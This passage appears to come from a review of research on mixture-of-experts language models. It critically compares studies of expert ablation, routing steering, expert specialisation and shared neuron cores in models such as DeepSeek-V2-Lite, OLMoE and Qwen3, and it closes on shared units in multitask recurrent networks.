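Cheng and colleagues disabled the same half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite in several ways. Perplexity rose from 9 to 17 when the remaining experts kept their weights, and to 258,622 when the team rescaled those weights. Rescaling can do harm even when no experts are disabled. With 16 experts per token, OLMoE had a perplexity of 10.8 with its normal weights and 88.8 with rescaled ones. Models that already rescale their weights in training, such as Qwen3, do not have this problem.

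Wang and colleagues write that they "re-normalize the remaining routing distribution", which could mean rescaling before or after selecting six experts. If they rescaled the weights of all remaining experts before selection, they followed the model's own rule and something else caused the damage. If they rescaled after selection, they probably amplified the remaining experts severely, but even that may not fully explain the damage. Cheng and colleagues changed all 26 MoE layers, and perplexity rose by an average factor of about 1.5 per layer. A single layer would have to be unusually sensitive to ruin the answers, though removing a committee also leaves less weight and so amplifies the remaining experts more.

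The measured loss also depends on the answer format. Cheng and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four options, so DeepSeek-V2-Lite still scored 25.2%, the level of guessing, even with rescaled weights and a perplexity of 258,622. In the committee study, the model had to produce a recognisable answer, so its scores may overstate how much it had lost.

When half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts were disabled and the remaining weights were left unchanged, its accuracy fell from 83% to 79% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but from 66% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems that required a written solution. A study that used only one of these tasks would find the disabled experts either nearly irrelevant or essential, depending on which task it used.

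The tests also cover different tokens. Engmann and colleagues changed one position and measured the prediction of the next token, which left the rest of the context intact for later layers to use. Masking an expert throughout a prompt alters every token the answer depends on, so the damage can build up and the test can detect an expert that matters only at rare positions.

For a related reason, a control based on only a few random removals can mislead. Cheng and colleagues disabled a random quarter of the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, a small model from IBM, and let the router choose replacements. Two draws raised perplexity from 8 to 21 and 25, but a third raised it to 746. This would be expected if a few experts are indispensable and only the third draw included one. A handful of draws could miss such experts altogether, or include one and make any other removal look harmless by comparison.

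### An experiment to decide between the explanations

DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the natural model for a decisive test, and layer 21 is a good place to start. The committee there is a single expert with 22% of the routing mass. The other five selected experts share the remaining 78%, so it should be possible to find one that the model uses about as much on the same questions. A committee that holds 70% of the mass has no such match, because only 30% is left for the other experts.

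The test would remove the committee expert, its match and many random experts from the same layer, one at a time. It would repeat each removal with the survivors' weights unchanged, with replacements under the model's own rule, and with rescaling. It would also rescale the weights without removing anything. For scoring, it would use both written answers and the probabilities of the four options, separately for each subject. The explanations make different predictions:

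| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model needs the committee | The committee expert does more damage than its match in every subject, under every weighting and scoring method |
| The layer is fragile | The match does about as much damage |
| Rescaling causes the damage | Rescaling alone does similar damage, and removal without rescaling does little |
| The model loses the answer format | Accuracy recovers when the scorer compares the four options |
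| The first token is disturbed | The damage disappears when the first token keeps all its experts |

More than one of these could be true. A last step would be to remove the committees from all 26 MoE layers at once, since a committee in one layer may be dispensable only because others can compensate. The committees would be chosen separately in each layer, and the control should again be experts with similar use, where they exist. If removing all the committees did no more damage than removing those experts, the committees would be heavily used but not especially necessary.

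## Are the remaining experts specialists that are called on when needed?

Even if a model can do without its committees, the router may still select the experts outside them for particular tasks. The committee study offered little evidence for this, since the router spread chemical symbols over many experts. Other teams have looked for specialists directly, but they disagree about what experts specialise in.

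### Two early reports

The disagreement goes back to the first widely used open MoE models. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Their model, Mixtral-8x7B, selects two of eight experts per token. They compared its use of experts across sections of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source. In all three layers they examined, the model used the experts in nearly the same proportions for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The patterns they did find seemed to follow syntax more than subject, such as indentation in code always going to the same experts.

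*OLMoE* (2024), the report on one of the models in the committee study, came to the opposite conclusion. It measures specialisation as

$$S(E, D) = \frac{N_{E,D}}{N_D},$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from source $D$ and $N_{E,D}$ is how many of them use expert $E$. The average is 12.5%, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts. For arXiv text, one expert in the first layer scored nearly 100%. Many others were far above or below the average on particular sources, while general web text used the experts much more evenly. On the same measure, Mixtral stayed close to its average of 25% for every source. The OLMoE team suspects that Mixtral's experts all started from the weights of one dense model, which limited how far they could diverge. The number of experts may matter too, since an expert that processes a quarter of all tokens has little room to be narrow.

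A high $S$ means that the router selects the expert for most arXiv tokens, but it may select the expert just as often for tokens from other sources. A core expert selected for every token would score 100% on every source. The evidence for specialisation is therefore the difference in $S$ between sources.

*OpenMoE* (2024) found that experts specialised most strongly by token, fairly clearly by natural language, and not clearly by programming language. By then, topics, languages and words were all candidates for what experts specialise in.

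### Boosting a supposed specialist

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tried to settle the matter by intervening. They first estimate how much each token in a domain's questions influences the model's loss, and call the most influential 15–50% "domain-specific". An expert's score is then

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big],$$

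where $P(e \mid D)$ is how often the expert is active on the domain and the bracket is the difference between the shares of influential and other tokens among those it processes. The top-scoring experts count as domain-specific.

This score does not compare one domain with another. An expert that is active on 40% of tokens, 60% of them influential, scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. One that is active on 8% of tokens, 90% of them influential, scores 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. The more active expert scores higher, and it could do so in every other domain too. A committee member would then count as a specialist in every domain.

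To steer the model, Do and colleagues multiply the router's weight for the chosen experts by a factor $\alpha$ and leave the others alone:

$$\tilde{w}_e = \begin{cases} \alpha\, w_e & \text{if } e \text{ is domain-specific} \\ w_e & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One team tripled the weight of a single expert in each of ten models and tested the models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%, and the team concludes that domain-specific experts exist.

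That conclusion needs a control in which the team boosts random or equally busy experts, and there is none. Without it, expertise may not be the reason for the gain, because changing the route can itself improve a model's results. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choices with other sets of experts of the same size. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, there were consistently better sets that the router did not select.

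Some of the paper's own results also support this. Boosting the chemistry experts raised GPT-OSS-120B's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%. An earlier steering method, which boosts experts associated with "thinking" rather than chemistry, reached 78.0%, and light fine-tuning reached 79.8%. Since three such different methods worked about equally well, the original score was probably low for some general reason, such as answers that never finished. The choice of experts did matter in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where boosting the thinking experts lowered the average over four subjects by 2.4 points and boosting the domain experts raised it by 3.7.

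The results of varying $\alpha$ are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these experts are specialists. In GPT-OSS-20B, raising the weights of 20 supposed biology experts fivefold increased accuracy on biology from 76.4% to 78.7%, but cutting the same weights to a tenth also raised it slightly, to 77.0%. If those experts supplied the model's biology knowledge, suppressing them should have lowered accuracy. Oddly, boosting only five or ten of them lowered accuracy to about 73%.

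Do and colleagues also report gains on "non-target domains", but these are other tests in the same subjects (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, and competition mathematics). They did not test whether boosting the mathematics experts changed biology scores, which would have shown whether the effect is specific to a subject. The study is good evidence that changing the routing can raise scores, but weak evidence that the experts are specialists.

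*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* compares blocking a specialist expert with blocking a random one. Its small model has 1,024 tiny experts per layer, each of which can write in only one direction. Blocking a time-related expert cut the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert cut the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the model uses at most about a dozen experts per layer for each token, so a random one would usually have been inactive anyway. Blocking another active expert would be a fairer control. Only about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, even though the model was built to have simple experts.

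### One narrow job or many unrelated ones?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that earlier work looked for specialists at the wrong scale. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. The roles were much narrower than whole subjects. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics papers, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. They call these "fine-grained task experts".

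They tested the descriptions on 30 randomly chosen experts in three layers of OLMoE. For each expert, a language model used only the description to write 20 new sentences, each containing a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score. The tested expert usually ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the router selected the tested expert 20% of the time.

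The 80% is weak evidence because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so a random expert would be absent from a given token 87.5% of the time. On the control sentences, the tested experts were selected slightly more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Ranking in the top eight also shows little more than that an expert was selected, because only eight experts contribute anything. The main evidence is that the router consistently selected an expert on sentences written for it and seldom on the others. This contrast supports the descriptions as accounts of when an expert is used, but the team did not remove any experts, so it is unclear whether the model needed them for the target word.

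The descriptions may also cover only part of an expert's work, because they come from the passages in which its output was largest. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a typical expert has many unrelated jobs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few of its many thousands of learned features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best explained why the router selected it, then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

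An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were a random assortment. The averages were 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. One expert was active both for instructions to a C compiler and for herbs and spices.

Requiring a specialist's features to fall in one cluster is strict, since a mathematics expert could easily have features in separate clusters for geometry, algebra and statistics. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, which may scatter the features of experts with overlapping functions. Even so, an average of 11 clusters is closer to a random assortment than to a single subject.

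Lasy and colleagues also repeated Herbst's procedure under stricter scoring. Herbst and colleagues had tested each description on equal numbers of passages where the expert was and was not active, and most scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on that test. In Lasy and colleagues' version, the expert was active on only 15% of the passages, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. Herbst's method scored 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19% of its descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list several unrelated jobs, scored 0.60.

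### What each view predicts for the Pile

The two views predict different patterns of use across the Pile's sections. Lasy and colleagues measured an expert's preference for a section $u$ as

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E \mid u)}{p(E)}.$$

The left side is the section's share of the expert's tokens divided by the section's share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this equals the OLMoE report's measure divided by how often the expert is used overall. A preference of 1 means the expert is used as often in that section as it is overall.

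Each layer in gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and selects four per token. If the text came from eight equally large sections and each section had four experts of its own, every expert would have a preference of 8 for its own section and 0 for the other seven. If each expert instead had many small, unrelated jobs scattered over the sections, nearly all its preferences would be close to 1.

On about 10 million tokens from 16 sections of the Pile, the preferences in gpt-oss-20b clustered tightly around 1, though a few experts had strong preferences for sections such as GitHub or arXiv. This is evidence against experts specialising in broad subjects, at least if those subjects match the Pile's sections. It does not show that each expert has many functions, because a core expert that was active on every token would have a preference of 1 for every section. An expert that processed only commas would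 too, if commas were equally common in every section.

Load balancing helps explain why experts might combine unrelated jobs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average expert processes 6.25% of all tokens, and load balancing pushes every expert towards that average. If a narrow topic accounts for 0.1% of tokens, an expert would need more than 60 such topics to reach 6.25%. Lasy and colleagues add that unrelated topics interfere less when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together.

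### Java, web pages and fitness

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found much more coherent specialists in Qwen3-30B-A3B by asking what each expert contributes, not when it is selected. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an MoE layer. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one term per expert, plus a constant:

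$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i.$$

Here $g_j$ is the router's weight for expert $j$, $u_j$ is the expert's output, $w_i$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for the feature, and $b_i$ is the constant. For example, if $g_j$ is 0.2 and $w_i \cdot u_j$ is 5, expert $j$ contributes 1 to the feature.

An expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the positive contributions, averaged over a large body of text. In the three layers studied, 85% to 93% of features had one or two dominant experts. Contributions were also more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature on average, while the highest-weighted expert held 23% of the weight.

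Many experts in that layer specialised in a recognisable subject. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features it dominated concerned Java, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. For another, 78.6% concerned website front ends, compared with 3.5% for the other experts. A language model sorted the 128 experts into eleven groups, the largest of which were computing (28 experts), text form such as punctuation and encoding errors (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). Some experts covered unrelated subjects, such as expert 72, which combined algorithms with physical fitness.

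This result need not contradict that of Lasy and colleagues. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, two to four times as many as the models they studied, so each can be more specialised. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that their descriptions worked best in Qwen3. An expert may also process many tokens without adding much that is distinctive. Java is unlikely to make up 6.25% of ordinary text, so unless the Java expert is used unusually rarely, most of the tokens it processes must be something else. The tokens with the most routing weight for expert 72 were words such as "the", "and" and "of", which don't indicate either of its two fields.

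Zhuo and colleagues saw no sign of generalist experts, since most pairs of experts shared almost none of the features they dominated. This is evidence against a core in one sense, but their method counts every feature once, however often it is active. Suppose one expert dominates ten features that are each active on half of all tokens, and another dominates 5,000 features that are each active on one token in a million. The second expert dominates 500 times as many features, but the first accounts for 1,000 times as many activations. A core that did a few very common jobs would therefore look small on this measure. The committee study examined the same model, so an obvious next step would be to compare its committees with these lists of features.

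### Languages and tasks

Specialisation by language has better causal support than specialisation by topic. The evidence includes the Arabic module in Command A+ and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, in which Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues compared routing on translations of the same sentences. They found that languages share experts mainly in the middle layers. Medical and mathematical text showed the opposite pattern, though more weakly, as its routing differed most from that of general text in the middle layers.

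The team then identified language experts and task experts. Language experts were those the router selected for at least 30 percentage points more tokens in some other language than in general English text. Task experts met the same threshold for English mathematical or medical text. No expert in any of the four models was both, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because so few experts qualified. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, only 9 of 512 experts counted as mathematics experts. If 5% of the experts in those layers were language experts, the two groups would have no overlap 63% of the time by chance.

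Disabling language experts did little harm in the middle layers but caused a large drop in performance in the early and late layers. The reverse was true of task experts. The team also boosted the middle-layer experts that each model used for mathematics in English, and tested the models on school mathematics in ten other languages.

| Model | Experts boosted | Average in ten other languages | Change in English |
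|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | −0.4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | −0.4 |

The gains are small and may be inflated, because the team tuned the settings for each model. But the same kind of boost did harm when applied slightly outside the middle layers, so the effect does not come from just any change in routing. The English results also count against a simple reading of Do and colleagues, because English scores should have risen too if boosting mathematics experts improved mathematics in general. A better explanation is that the router already uses these experts well in English but too little in other languages.

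Even a clear language expert may also process other text. Lasy and colleagues point out that Spanish may make up only a small fraction of the text that activates an expert, even if that expert is often active on Spanish. According to *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), languages with plenty of training data rely on shared experts, while those with little depend more on their own experts, and models still perform worse on them.

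### Specialists on a committee

An expert can be specialised and still be used in every domain. Suppose a layer selects one expert per token. In both law and chemistry texts, 30% of tokens go to an expert for articles, 25% to one for prepositions and 20% to one for punctuation. The remaining 25% are split evenly among five legal experts in law texts and five chemical experts in chemistry texts. The three most used experts are the same in both subjects, so the overlap is 1, even though every expert is narrowly specialised and ten of the 13 are used in only one subject.

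Load balancing discourages such uneven use over a whole body of text, but the committee study examined only the last token of each exam question. Experts that specialised in producing the answer letter would form a committee at that token in all nine domains, and chemistry specialists could have been active earlier in the question.

Whether such specialists amount to a recruited periphery depends on their speciality:

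| Speciality | When the router selects the expert | What it implies for recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Throughout text on one subject | The periphery serves particular tasks, as the hypothesis claims |
| Language | Throughout text in one language | The periphery serves particular languages, but different subjects may share it |
| Syntax | Wherever a construction occurs | Selection changes from token to token, and common constructions make an expert look like part of the core |
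| Token | Wherever a word occurs | Subjects use different experts only as far as their vocabulary differs |

Ordinary training may not make experts specialise in whole tasks. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), models trained in the usual way, with or without load balancing, showed no clear match between tasks and experts. Adding an explicit reward for task-based routing sent each task mostly to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same.

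Whole experts may also be too large a unit for testing whether experts are recruited by topic. Removing expert 72 to test its role in algorithms would also remove whatever it contributes on fitness. If the expert uses different neurons for the two topics, only a test at the level of neurons could separate its two roles.

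## Is there a shared core among the neurons inside experts?

A model can use the same expert in every subject but rely on different neurons within it for each. Suppose the router sends all legal and chemistry text to one expert with 1,000 neurons, and legal text relies on 100 of them while chemistry text relies on a different 100. The two subjects then overlap completely if we count experts and not at all if we count neurons. Subjects that share a neuron always share its expert, because each neuron belongs to only one expert.

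*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) treats each neuron as a tiny expert and finds that most are almost inactive on any given token, which leaves plenty of room for a core and a periphery within each expert. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, switched off the least active neurons at each token in six MoE models. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, kept 95% of its average benchmark score with 89% of its expert neurons off, while the smallest could do so with only 27% off. They also looked inside one expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, keeping only the most active 5% of neurons at each token of some Wikipedia text. Fewer than ten of its 512 neurons were active more than 2,000 times, while the average neuron was active 235 times and 284 neurons were never active. That looks like a small core within the expert,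 but they tested only one kind of text, so the result doesn't show whether other domains use the same neurons.

### Scoring a neuron

Zhou and colleagues compared neurons across domains. Their score starts from the output of an MoE layer at token $t$, which is a sum over experts $e$ and their neurons $i$:

$$y(t) = \sum_e p^e(t) \sum_i a_i^e(t)\, w_i^e.$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert (zero if the router did not select it), $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is its output vector, the fixed direction in which it writes to the residual stream. One neuron therefore contributes $p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\,w_i^e$. Squaring the lengths of these contributions, adding them up over a text $D$ and taking the square root gives the neuron's importance:

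$$I_i^e(D) = \|w_i^e\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2}.$$

For example, in a text of four tokens, the router might select neuron A's expert for every token with a weight of 0.1. If A always has an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 1, each contribution has length 0.3, so A scores √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. The router might select neuron B's expert only once, with a weight of 0.3. If B has an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 0.5, it contributes 0.9 and scores 0.9. B ranks higher even though A's contributions add up to more (1.2), because squaring favours large contributions over frequent ones. The score also measures only size, so a neuron can score highly even if later layers don't use its contribution or another neuron cancels it.

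The study covers six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each have one group of free-form text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code has only free-form text. Each group has 128 documents, half for discovery and half for validation. In every layer, the team selected the highest-scoring neurons for each group. To compare two of these sets, they counted the neurons that appeared in both and divided by the size of one set.

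### Overlap between domains

The table shows the results when each set holds the top 6.25% of a layer's routed neurons, or about 4,100 to 8,200 neurons. Random sets would overlap by 6.25%. The last column is an upper limit calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Same group, new documents | Different groups | In one group's set only | In all nine sets, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
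| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 38% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 35% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 34% | 12% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 58% | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74% | 24% | 28% | 17% |

Two groups of documents share two to four times as many neurons as expected by chance, but on average at least three quarters of each group's set is missing from the other's. Some of this difference is noise, since new documents from the same group change 26% to 42% of the set. Even allowing for this, the overlap between groups is only a quarter to a third of the overlap within a group.

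The figures for Qwen3 and OLMoE convert to Jaccard overlaps of 0.09 and 0.13, whereas the committee study found 0.87 for experts. Measuring neurons instead of experts explains only part of this difference, because the committee study used one token per exam question, while the Qwen3 and OLMoE scores cover whole documents.

The overlap between groups is larger, relative to chance, among the highest-scoring neurons. In the top 1%, it is 8% to 13%, about ten times the value expected at random. If there is a core, it is probably concentrated there.

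### How many neurons do all the groups share?

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many neurons appear in all nine sets, but their averages limit the number. A neuron in one group's set can also appear in up to eight others. If $O$ is the average overlap between groups, the average number of other sets is $8O$. Let $u$ be the fraction of neurons in no other set and $f$ the fraction in all eight. The remaining $1-u-f$ appear in at least one other set, so

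$$8O \ge 8f + (1-u-f), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f \le \frac{8O-(1-u)}{7}.$$

For Qwen3, the limit is (1.31 − 0.62)/7, or about 10%. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to the limit. In OLMoE the limit is 17% of each set, which is nearly 700 neurons per layer and about 1% of the layer's total. The hypothesized core is small, so the low overlaps do not rule it out.

Most of the sharing is narrower, however. Neurons in more than one set appear in only about three of the nine on average. The groups that overlap most are usually two formats of the same material. In five models, the two medical groups overlapped most, at 41% to 52%, and in OLMoE the two Chinese groups shared 61%. A neuron in only one set may therefore be specific to a format as well as to a domain.

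### What expert use and common tokens explain

Routing could produce these patterns without any specialised neurons. If the order of importance within each expert were always the same, two groups would differ only in how many neurons they took from each expert. An expert that supplied 30 neurons to one set and 20 to another would then contribute 20 shared neurons. Writing $n_e(d)$ for the number that expert $e$ supplies to group $d$, and $k$ for the size of each set, the overlap would be

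$$O_{\text{route}}(d,c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \min\big(n_e(d),\, n_e(c)\big).$$

This is 29% to 49% in the six models, well above the actual overlap of 15% to 24%. So groups use partly different neurons even within the experts they share. Noise in the selection also lowers the actual overlap, but documents from the same group still overlap far more.

The team also divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens the router sent to the expert, so that experts that received more tokens had no advantage. In a further control, they scored neurons only on the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occur in every group.

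| Scoring, top 6.25% of neurons | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 58–74% | 15–24% |
| Adjusted for how often the model uses each expert | 49–64% | 16–27% |
| Only tokens found in every group | 72–86% | 29–48% |

Identical tokens raise the overlap between groups considerably, to almost half of each set in OLMoE. Token identity, which explains much of the routing in early layers, therefore accounts for some of the sharing among neurons too. But the gap between the two columns remains at 37 to 43 percentage points, so the models use different neurons for the same token in different domains. Since two of the groups are Chinese, the common tokens are probably mostly punctuation and numerals, and neurons that respond to those in every domain are a core only in a limited sense.

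### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Each domain's neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts, but few experts belong to one domain. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that appear in only one group's set, here called exclusive neurons, and looked for experts that were "enriched" for a group. An expert is enriched if the group's share of its exclusive neurons is significantly higher than expected from the whole layer. For example, if 40% of an expert's exclusive neurons belong to mathematics, compared with 10% in the whole layer, the expert has four times the expected share.

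For each group, 13% to 23% of experts are enriched, and these experts hold 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. With nine groups, an average expert is enriched for one or two of them but also holds neurons from others. The router's choices follow the same pattern on new documents. In Qwen3, the experts enriched for a group receive 40% of that group's expert selections and 14% of the selections for other groups. In Qwen1.5, the shares are much closer, at 27% and 23%.

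This resolves part of the dispute over specialisation. An expert with many mathematics neurons will tend to receive more mathematical text, so routing favours a domain. The same expert also receives medical text, for which other neurons matter, so experts don't divide cleanly by domain. This is consistent with the unrelated functions that Lasy and colleagues found within single experts.

Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, favour studying whole experts. They found that neurons in MoE models mix fewer concepts than neurons in dense models, and argue that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs, so researchers can treat the expert as one module. The finding about neurons helps studies that count them, because it makes a widely used neuron less likely to have several unrelated functions. It is weaker evidence that experts are coherent, since one expert can contain neurons that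 each mix few concepts but serve different domains.

### Pruning and ablation

Much of what lies outside the top sets is neither core nor useful periphery, at least for the tasks tested. Zhou and colleagues scored neurons on eleven groups, adding finance and law to the original nine, and removed the quarter with the lowest total scores in each layer. The models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on a broad set of tasks.

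Removing half the neurons reduced performance to between 61% and 88% of the original. An alternative rule, which kept neurons with a high relative score in any single group, did worse in five of the six models. It may be best to keep broadly useful neurons when space is limited, although adding up scores also gives more weight to groups whose scores are large overall.

Removing the highest-scoring neurons did far more damage. The team zeroed the top 10% for one group at a time and tested the model on tasks from the same domain. Without the code neurons, no model solved more than 0.4% of the programming problems, though Qwen3.5 had originally solved 98% of one set and 87% of the other. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced accuracy on school mathematics to at most 1.1%. Removing a random 10% never lowered performance on any task by more than 16 percentage points.

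Each domain clearly depends on its top neurons. But every removed set included neurons that other domains also use, and the team did not test one domain after removing another's neurons, such as mathematics after removing the code neurons. So the collapse could come from losing specialist neurons or from losing a shared core.

Any neuron in all nine sets must be in the set for free-form Chinese text. Removing that entire set from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, only from 84% to 77%, so the neurons common to all nine sets are not essential for this exam in that model. Removing the set for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score to 37%. Qwen3.6 gave similar results. In Qwen3 and Qwen1.5, removing either set lowered the score to 27% to 30%, close to guessing, so these models could still have a shared core that is necessary for the exam.

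Qwen3.5 also has a shared expert, which stayed fully active throughout and may do some of the common work. Park and colleagues found that neurons in shared experts affect accuracy more than neurons in routed ones. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model needed as little as 2% of the parameters in its active routed experts.

### Removing the neurons that every task needs

In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested directly for shared neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE. For each of eight tasks, they ranked neurons by Fisher importance and kept the top half. Fisher importance is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights, and it estimates how much small changes to those weights would alter the model's predictions. The eight tasks had 4.88% of neurons in common, compared with the 0.4% expected if each half were chosen independently at random.

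| Neurons removed | Knowledge | Code | General reasoning | Competition mathematics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| 4.01% that no task kept | 61.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| 4.88% that all tasks kept | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 12 neurons for school mathematics | 56.7 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing the common neurons destroyed performance on every task. This is the strongest evidence so far for a necessary core among neurons, though it comes from one model. He and colleagues did not remove random neurons as a control, but Zhou and colleagues provide a rough comparison. In the chat version of the same model, they removed a random 10% of routed neurons, about twice as many as He and colleagues removed, and this lowered scores by at most 7 points on any of nine tasks.

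In the last row of the table, removing just 12 neurons ruined the mathematics scores but left the knowledge scores almost intact. It also cut attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers, so these neurons probably maintain an attention sink, as the super experts do. They may well be among the common neurons, but they cannot explain the whole collapse, because removing them barely affected knowledge.

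Similar neurons could account for part of the damage in the domain ablations. Because the importance score squares each contribution, a neuron with a very large output on the first token would rank near the top for every group. Removing the "code" neurons could then stop a model from writing programs even if none of them specialised in code. Something like this may have happened by accident when Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of Qwen3's neurons. The model's scores on programming and competition mathematics fell to almost zero, but its multiple-choice scores were only 7 to 13 points below those of the model pruned by importance.

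A stricter test of the common neurons would compare removing them with removing the same number of equally important neurons that only some tasks need. If the second removal also ruined every task, the collapse would be due to losing important neurons, whether or not the tasks share them. This is a serious possibility, because the knowledge score of 1.7% is so far below guessing that it suggests the model had stopped producing usable answers.

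## Do networks without experts reuse the same units across tasks?

Nothing in the design of a dense network forces a choice of units, so any division of labour has to come from training.

### One small network and twenty tasks

Neuroscientists looked for shared units in small networks before anyone looked for them in large language models. In 2019, one group trained a single recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks like those that laboratories give to monkeys. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every moment, so it can hold information over time. The network received stimuli with a direction, in one or both of two channels, along with a cue to respond and a signal that identified the task. Some tasks required it to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and others in the opposite direction. Other tasks required it to remember a stimulus, compare two stimuli or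 sort them into categories.

To find out which units a task used, the group measured task variance. If $r_i(s)$ is the activity of unit $i$ when the stimulus is $s$, and task $A$ has $n$ stimuli, the variance at a given moment is

$$V_i(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\left(r_i(s) - \bar{r}_i\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the unit's average activity over the stimuli. A unit with an activity of 0.9 for a stimulus on the left and 0.1 for one on the right has a variance of 0.16. A unit with an activity of 0.8 for both has a variance of 0, however much the network relies on it. Task variance therefore shows whether a unit carries information about the stimulus, which is narrower than whether the task uses it. The group also divided each unit's values by the unit's own maximum. That made units easy to compare but discarded any sign of concentration.

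The units formed about 15 clusters, and the activity of each cluster had high variance in its own subset of tasks. The researchers then silenced one cluster at a time and retested every task. They found that one cluster was specialised for responding in the opposite direction, and two others for decisions about one channel or the other. Another served both simple perceptual decisions and tasks that compared a stimulus with a remembered one. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes shared by several tasks rather than to single tasks.

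The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function. The group trained 256 networks with different settings, and those that learned all the tasks had from 2 to 30 clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of tanh without negative values, had only two, the fewest the method allowed.

### Parts that several tasks share

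In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) clarified what the clusters do by examining how activity in such networks changes over time. If the inputs stay constant, the activity moves towards some states and away from others. States at which it would stay are called fixed points. For example, a network can remember a direction by settling at the matching point on a ring of fixed points, one for each direction.

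One network was trained on two memory tasks. It had to respond in the remembered direction in one task and in the opposite direction in the other. The network stored the direction in the same ring for both tasks, but earlier, while the stimulus was present, its activity moved towards a different fixed point in each. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. They had expected small networks to share motifs for lack of room, and they found that networks nearly ten times larger shared them too.

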